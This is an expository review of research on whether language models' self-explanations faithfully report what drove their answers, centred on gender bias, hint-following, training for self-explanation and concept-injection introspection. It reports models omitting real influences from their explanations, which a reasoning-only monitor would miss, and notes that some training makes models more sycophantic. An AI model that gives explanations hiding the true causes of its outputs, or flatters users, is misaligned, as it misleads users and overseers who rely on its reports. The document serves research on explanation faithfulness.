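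*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for other kinds of bias. It measured 11 biases in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was generally below 0.6. Even at 0.6, one would account for only 36 per cent of the variation in the other. Measurement error may explain part of the mismatch, but a monitor that checks only the reasoning would still miss many biased answers.

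### Predicting behaviour from explanations

Explanations can be useful even if they leave things out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, another language model, sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts its answer to a similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated:

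normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the observer on average.

The study covered 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the predictions of five observers. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

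The researchers then gave the observers an explanation by a different model that had chosen the same answer. Normalised gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations. This is evidence against the strongest form of Sarkar's argument, that a model has no more access to the causes of its answer than an outsider. But the advantage is small, and most of the benefit came from information another model could also supply.

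In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one such dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again meant that four men died. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

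The choices fit a preference for saving women much better than they fit the stated principle. However, each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how a model weighs the main factors, not an attempt to hide social bias. In the income task, for example, explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not when sex did. This doesn't rule out hidden gender bias in general, because sex may have had little effect on those predictions. The average normalised gain was only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, compared with 43 per cent for a diabetes task.

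An average gain can also hide a small gender bias. If gender changes 3 per cent of a model's decisions, an explanation that never mentions it could still help an observer predict the other 97 per cent. Explanations can therefore describe a model's main criteria fairly well and still fail to show whether it is sexist, so the positive results from Mayne and colleagues are compatible with the omissions that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring.

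### When only the wording changes

A faithful explanation should stay the same if the wording around it changes but the facts don't. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

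Szeider also gave the models a tool that was described as resetting their internal state to baseline but did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their strain ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although the task remained impossible. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Most of the drop came from the tool's description, not from the message it returned. In two of the four models, the drop persisted even when the instructions told the model to ignore such language.

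These ratings described a supposed state rather than the reasons for a decision, so they don't show how well models explain gender bias. But a tester could adapt the method by asking why a model chose a male candidate in chats that differ only in an irrelevant sentence. One chat might describe the model as "carefully checked for sexism" and another as "carefully checked for spelling". If its explanations cited gender much less often in the first chat, they would partly reflect that description rather than the decision.

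### Random answers and sensitive prompts

In all these tests, a chance change in the model's answer can look like an effect of the factor being tested. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model's answer can change between runs of the same prompt, or because of a missing comma. A different answer after a gender swap therefore doesn't prove that gender caused the change.

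If the model in the 200-prompt example also changed its answer 10 per cent of the time when the tester repeated the same prompt, about 20 of the 30 changes could be due to chance. If the explanations for those 20 changes mentioned gender as rarely as the explanations for unchanged answers did, they would account for about one of the six mentions. The other five would come from the ten real changes, so the explanations for real changes would mention gender about 50 per cent of the time, not 20 per cent.

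The same problem may make the hiring results look worse than they are. Random changes should favour women and men about equally, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a bias only if the changes significantly favoured one gender. But they measured how often the model mentioned gender across all the changed decisions. If 100 of 1,000 decisions changed, 65 in favour of women and 35 in favour of men, the bias would be 3 percentage points, and about 70 of the changes could be random. A model that correctly cited gender in only the other 30 would have a mention rate of 30 per cent, just low enough for the bias to count as unmentioned.

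Mayne and colleagues estimated how far randomness limited their results. For one Qwen model, even an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78 per cent, while the explanations gave 36 per cent. For a Gemma model, the figures were 91 and 35 per cent. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall in both models.

Testers can measure these effects by running each prompt many times and adding a control, such as replacing one man's name with another's. If that changes the answer as often as switching to a woman's name does, the result shows sensitivity to names rather than gender bias. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that altered prompts may contain unnatural patterns that affect the answer, so people should read a sample of them.

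### Whether a missing mention means an unfaithful explanation

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging an explanation by whether it mentions what influenced the answer. They argue that an explanation in ordinary language has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so it may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models with hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the explanations did not mention the hint.

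Other tests of the same explanations gave more favourable results. In one, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to unlearn a single step of its reasoning. Depending on the model and the test, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations contained reasoning that affected the answer.

The researchers also asked for many explanations of each answer. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint close to 90 per cent of the time for the Gemma model, but less than 50 per cent of the time for the others. They see this as a sign that explanations often omit the hint because they are incomplete. But a user normally reads only one explanation. If each explanation had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about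 89 per cent. For the hints hidden in formatting, asking for more explanations made little difference.

Their most important result is that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions it. Gender could have the same effect. A model might describe a female applicant as warm and a male one as decisive, then choose the man because the job needs decisiveness. This reasoning would lead to the decision, so replacing it with dots might change the answer, but it would not explain why the model described the two applicants differently.

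Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing mention doesn't make the whole explanation false. But the omission matters to someone investigating gender bias, whatever its cause, because it leaves out the fact they wanted to know. Tests of whether the reasoning affects the answer can't replace a gender swap, since sexist reasoning can affect the answer too.

### Stories and images

Nearly all these tests use questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether to interview an applicant. Mayne and colleagues say that extending them to free text is an open problem. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with any suitable measurement, such as a count of particular details. For a story about a mayor, a tester could count the passages about the mayor's looks, swap the mayor's gender and count again, then ask the model why it included those passages.

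An explanation can't cover every choice in a story. A model might give a true reason for putting a mayor in a silk dress but leave out why it made the crowd admire her. The tester would need to ask about one feature at a time and show that gender affects it across many stories.

None of these studies tested explanations of sexualisation or of generated images. The hair and bird tests used models that read images rather than generate them. The chatbot that explains a generated picture may not have made it, but a tester can still check a specific claim. Suppose the chatbot says that the woman engineer wore a low-cut top because the prompt asked for a "confident" woman. The tester could generate 100 pictures with that word and 100 without it. If low-cut tops were equally common in both sets, the explanation would be wrong. If they were more common with "confident", the tester could repeat the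 comparison with prompts for a man to see whether the word affects his clothes too.

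## Can models be trained to explain themselves better?

If a model's explanations leave gender out when it mattered, training might correct the omission, but success would depend on which ability the training improves. One ability is recognising bias in a text, such as noticing that the story in which a crowd admires the mayor in her silk dress dwells on her looks. Any attentive reader can do this, so it takes no self-knowledge. Two other abilities require information about the particular model. The first is predicting its own behaviour, for example by correctly forecasting, before writing anything, that it would describe a woman mayor's clothes more often than a man's. The second is reporting the cause of a single output, which here means stating correctly whether the word "woman" in the prompt led to the silk dress.

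### Recognising bias in a text

Even models from before the chatbot era could recognise some offensive text. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, showed a model a sentence and asked whether it contained, for example, a threat or sexually explicit language. They then compared the probabilities of the next word being "Yes" or "No":

score = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

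The sentences came from GPT-2, and the correct labels from Perspective API, an automatic scorer of offensive language. Across six attributes, the largest GPT-2 model averaged 72.7 per cent accuracy and the smallest did no better than chance. Google's T5 scored highest, at 87.3 per cent. Schick and colleagues called the ability self-diagnosis, but T5 was judging GPT-2's sentences, so its score measures how well it recognises these attributes in text rather than how well it can assess itself.

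They also used it to reduce bias while a model was writing. The program calculates each word's probability twice, once normally and once after an opening such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". If the opening makes a word more likely, the program multiplies the word's normal probability by:

e^(λ × (normal probability − probability after the opening))

For example, if "dress" has a normal probability of 0.02 and the opening raises it to 0.05, then with λ = 50 the factor is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, which makes "dress" much less likely. On a test where 50 per cent means no preference for stereotyped sentences about gender, the method moved three older models' scores from 58.0 to 51.9, from 55.3 to 54.2 and from 58.4 to 54.2 per cent, without requiring the models to explain anything.

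### Feeding a model's explanation back to it

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) tests a more recent method that does use explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo wrote stories about meeting people who work in 25 groups of occupations, 24 stories at a time. The researchers counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, showed the model the counts and asked it to explain them. They then asked for new stories, telling the model to consider its explanation and to balance ethnicities, and genders within each ethnicity. For comparison, they tried a prompt that only asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders".

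The table gives the percentage of occupation groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Request for balance | Request plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Adding the explanation helped only Claude. GPT-4 Turbo did worse than with the ordinary prompt, and women outnumbered men in 68 per cent of the groups. There was little imbalance to correct overall because women made up 51.5 per cent of each model's characters from the start. The measure is also strict, as tossing a fair coin for each character would give an exact 12–12 split only 16 per cent of the time. The models were therefore probably already balancing each batch as they wrote it, and a user who asks for one story at a time might see a different pattern.

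The results for ethnicity were better. Dimgba and colleagues report that representation improved by 2 to 20 per cent. For combinations of gender and ethnicity, their method significantly beat the simple request for balance in all three models. However, that gain could be due to the wording, because only their prompt asked for balance "within each ethnicity", which is what the comparison measured.

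An explanation could help correct a model's output even if it were false. Claude attributed the many white and Asian managers in its stories to Western media and its training data. Even if that was wrong, the explanation repeated that white and Asian characters were overrepresented, which is enough to show what a model should change. Dimgba and colleagues note that the explanations never contradicted the stories, but the models had been given the counts before explaining them, so agreement was to be expected. The researchers treat the explanations as text that reveals patterns, without claiming that they describe human-like reasoning.

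A control with false explanations would help to settle this. Three groups of prompts could include the same counts and the same request for balance. The first would add the model's own explanation, the second an invented one (say, that the model had chosen names alphabetically), and the third no explanation. If the invented explanation worked as well as the model's own, the method would still be useful, but its success would not be evidence that the model could correctly explain why its stories were unbalanced. The paper's main results include no such comparison.

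### Training a model to predict what would change its answer

Experiments that test a model's explanations can also supply training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice exam questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and, if so, to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that result.

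| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Here, predicting behaviour is close to reporting a cause, because if removing the hint would change the answer, the hint influenced it. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

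Qwen's lead over Llama suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself. Llama did better when both models learned to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama represented, so Qwen wasn't simply the better explainer. But a slightly older version of Llama described those patterns as well as Llama did. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internals, and a close relative of a model may explain it as well as the model can.

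Training also changes the model, which creates a problem. Li and colleagues tested the explanations against a fixed copy of the original, so a trained model could describe its former self accurately and its present self badly. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while limiting how far its other answers could drift:

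training loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original answers

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, and its explanations tended to match the new behaviour, even though every explanation in its training described the original behaviour. Where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for exam hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63 per cent for refusals. With λ set to zero, the explanations fitted the original behaviour better.

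The explanations also continued to match the model's behaviour when other training changed it, such as training on warm, empathetic replies, which makes models more sycophantic. This matters because developers keep retraining their models and may not want to repeat every experiment each time.

Guo and colleagues can't yet fully explain when this training works. In one experiment, a model's explanations kept up with changes in its behaviour only if at least about 70 per cent of the training examples correctly described its current behaviour. Yet training Qwen on Llama's explanations also worked, although the two models' correct explanations matched in only 53 per cent of cases. Qwen's accuracy was lower this way, at 69 per cent, compared with 88 per cent when it was trained on its own explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence about the cause is mixed, and they trained and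 tested each model on only one kind of task.

A developer could apply the same method to gender by swapping the gender in thousands of job applications, recording which decisions changed, and training the model to predict the changes. But Guo and colleagues found that training teaches little if behaviour almost never changes, because the model learns to give the same answer every time. Arcuschin and colleagues found that gender shifted hiring decisions by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, so the correct answer for most examples would probably be "would not change". The developer would need to select many borderline applications in which swapping the gender changed the decision.

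### Rewarding explanations for mentioning the cause

A model can learn to predict whether something influenced its answer and still leave that influence out of its explanations. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The phi correlation between the models' predictions and the actual changes rose from about −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the same models explained their answers in their own words, they often gave generic statements and did not mention the influence.

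The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations. Each explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or if it left out one that had made no difference. Otherwise it received 0. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training favoured those with above-average rewards.

After this training, the phi correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The researchers also inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and report values of 0.66 and 0.61 for these. The paper gives the same two figures for its yes-or-no test with hints, so one pair may be a mistake.

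The models' ability to admit an influence carried over to new sets of questions much better than to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on random words, scored just 0.18 on hints. The same training didn't help Qwen with hints, and training on hints didn't help either model with random words. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to admit following a teacher's hint will also admit being influenced by an applicant's gender.

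The improvement may also be partly illusory. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered before training and didn't update the labels afterwards, so the models' decisions may have changed to match them. Explanations became shorter too, especially when the model mentioned no influence, which could leave a human reviewer with less to check.

Phi would probably be lower in practice, because the researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. In a balanced test, a value of 0.54 could mean that explanations mention 77 per cent of the insertions that change the answer and 23 per cent of those that don't. Suppose a model had the same rates for gender in 1,000 hiring decisions, and gender changed 30 of them. Its explanations would mention gender in about 23 of those 30 decisions and in about 223 of the other 970, so roughly nine in ten mentions would be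 false alarms. Gender would have changed only about 7 of the 754 decisions whose explanations didn't mention it, so a reader could be fairly confident that gender hadn't changed any one of them.

### Can a model detect what happens inside it?

All of this training teaches a model to match the results of outside tests. Other researchers have asked whether models can detect their own internal states without being taught to. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding a concept to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. For "bread", he recorded a model's activity when a prompt mentioned bread and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the difference back while the model was answering whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

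At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before using the word for the concept, because it could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

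The models still usually failed. Sometimes a model denied detecting anything even though the concept affected its wording, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm" after an injection of "ocean". Stronger injections could make it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Lindsey also warns that the models may have made up the details they gave about how an injection felt.

A related experiment tested whether a model can recognise an answer as its own. The researcher inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude then called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, Claude wrongly accepted the reply as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its internal state as well as on the text.

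Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best setting for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any setting.

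The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen guessed "apple" in 75 per cent of its 4,733 wrong answers, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could detect part of the content, wrong guesses for "trumpets" should tend towards music.

Other results also suggest that the injection made Qwen more likely to talk about the concept, which it then named as its answer. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when they had injected it into later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones.

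Even the detection results need caution. At many settings, the models were just as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model as when asked about themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen also claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the ability to detect them is real. They compare it to a well-known theory of human introspection, in which people notice something has affected them and then invent a plausible cause.

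The reply doesn't settle what happens in Claude, because the researchers tested other models. But Lindsey found something similar when he injected random patterns into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named showed no clear pattern.

### Why a stereotype may go undetected

If a model can only notice that something unusual is happening inside it, then when asked why it made the surgeon a man, it would fill in a familiar cause. "Bias in my training data" could be that kind of answer, like "apple". Lindsey counts an accurate statement as introspection only if it is also grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the model's internal state had been different. A stock reply about training data fails that test even when it is true.

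Models may also find it harder to detect a stereotype than an injected concept. Injections disturb a model from outside, whereas a stereotype learned in training is part of how it normally processes text. A mechanism that responds to disturbances might therefore miss the stereotype when the model writes a surgeon as male. The injection experiments didn't test this, and Lederman and Mahowald note that other kinds of self-knowledge may work differently.

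*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that leading models had some privileged access to their own behaviour, but good performance on tests of self-knowledge didn't carry over easily between models or tasks. A developer who wants to rely on a model's reports of its own gender bias would therefore need to test that model on gender, in the task people will use it for.

### Stories, sexualisation and generated images

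Sexualisation in stories would be particularly hard for models to explain. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they struggled when the behaviour was a long output such as a story. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) examined a model's description of how it had written a creative piece and argued that the description wasn't valid introspection. They did accept a simpler case as introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

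None of these studies tested whether a model can explain why it sexualised someone. Schick and colleagues' work on "sexually explicit language" came closest, but a text can be sexually explicit regardless of whom it describes or what the user requested. A model could be trained on hand-marked pairs of stories that differ only in a character's gender, to predict which sexualised passages would disappear if the gender were swapped. Marking the stories would take far more human work than checking whether an exam answer changed from A to B.

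None of the studies involved an image generator either. A chat model explaining another model's pictures would lack the advantage Qwen had in explaining itself. But Llama, once trained, predicted Qwen's answers far better than untrained Qwen did. A chat model trained on the results of thousands of paired image requests might therefore learn to predict when the word "woman" leads to a low-cut top, even without access to the generator's internal workings.
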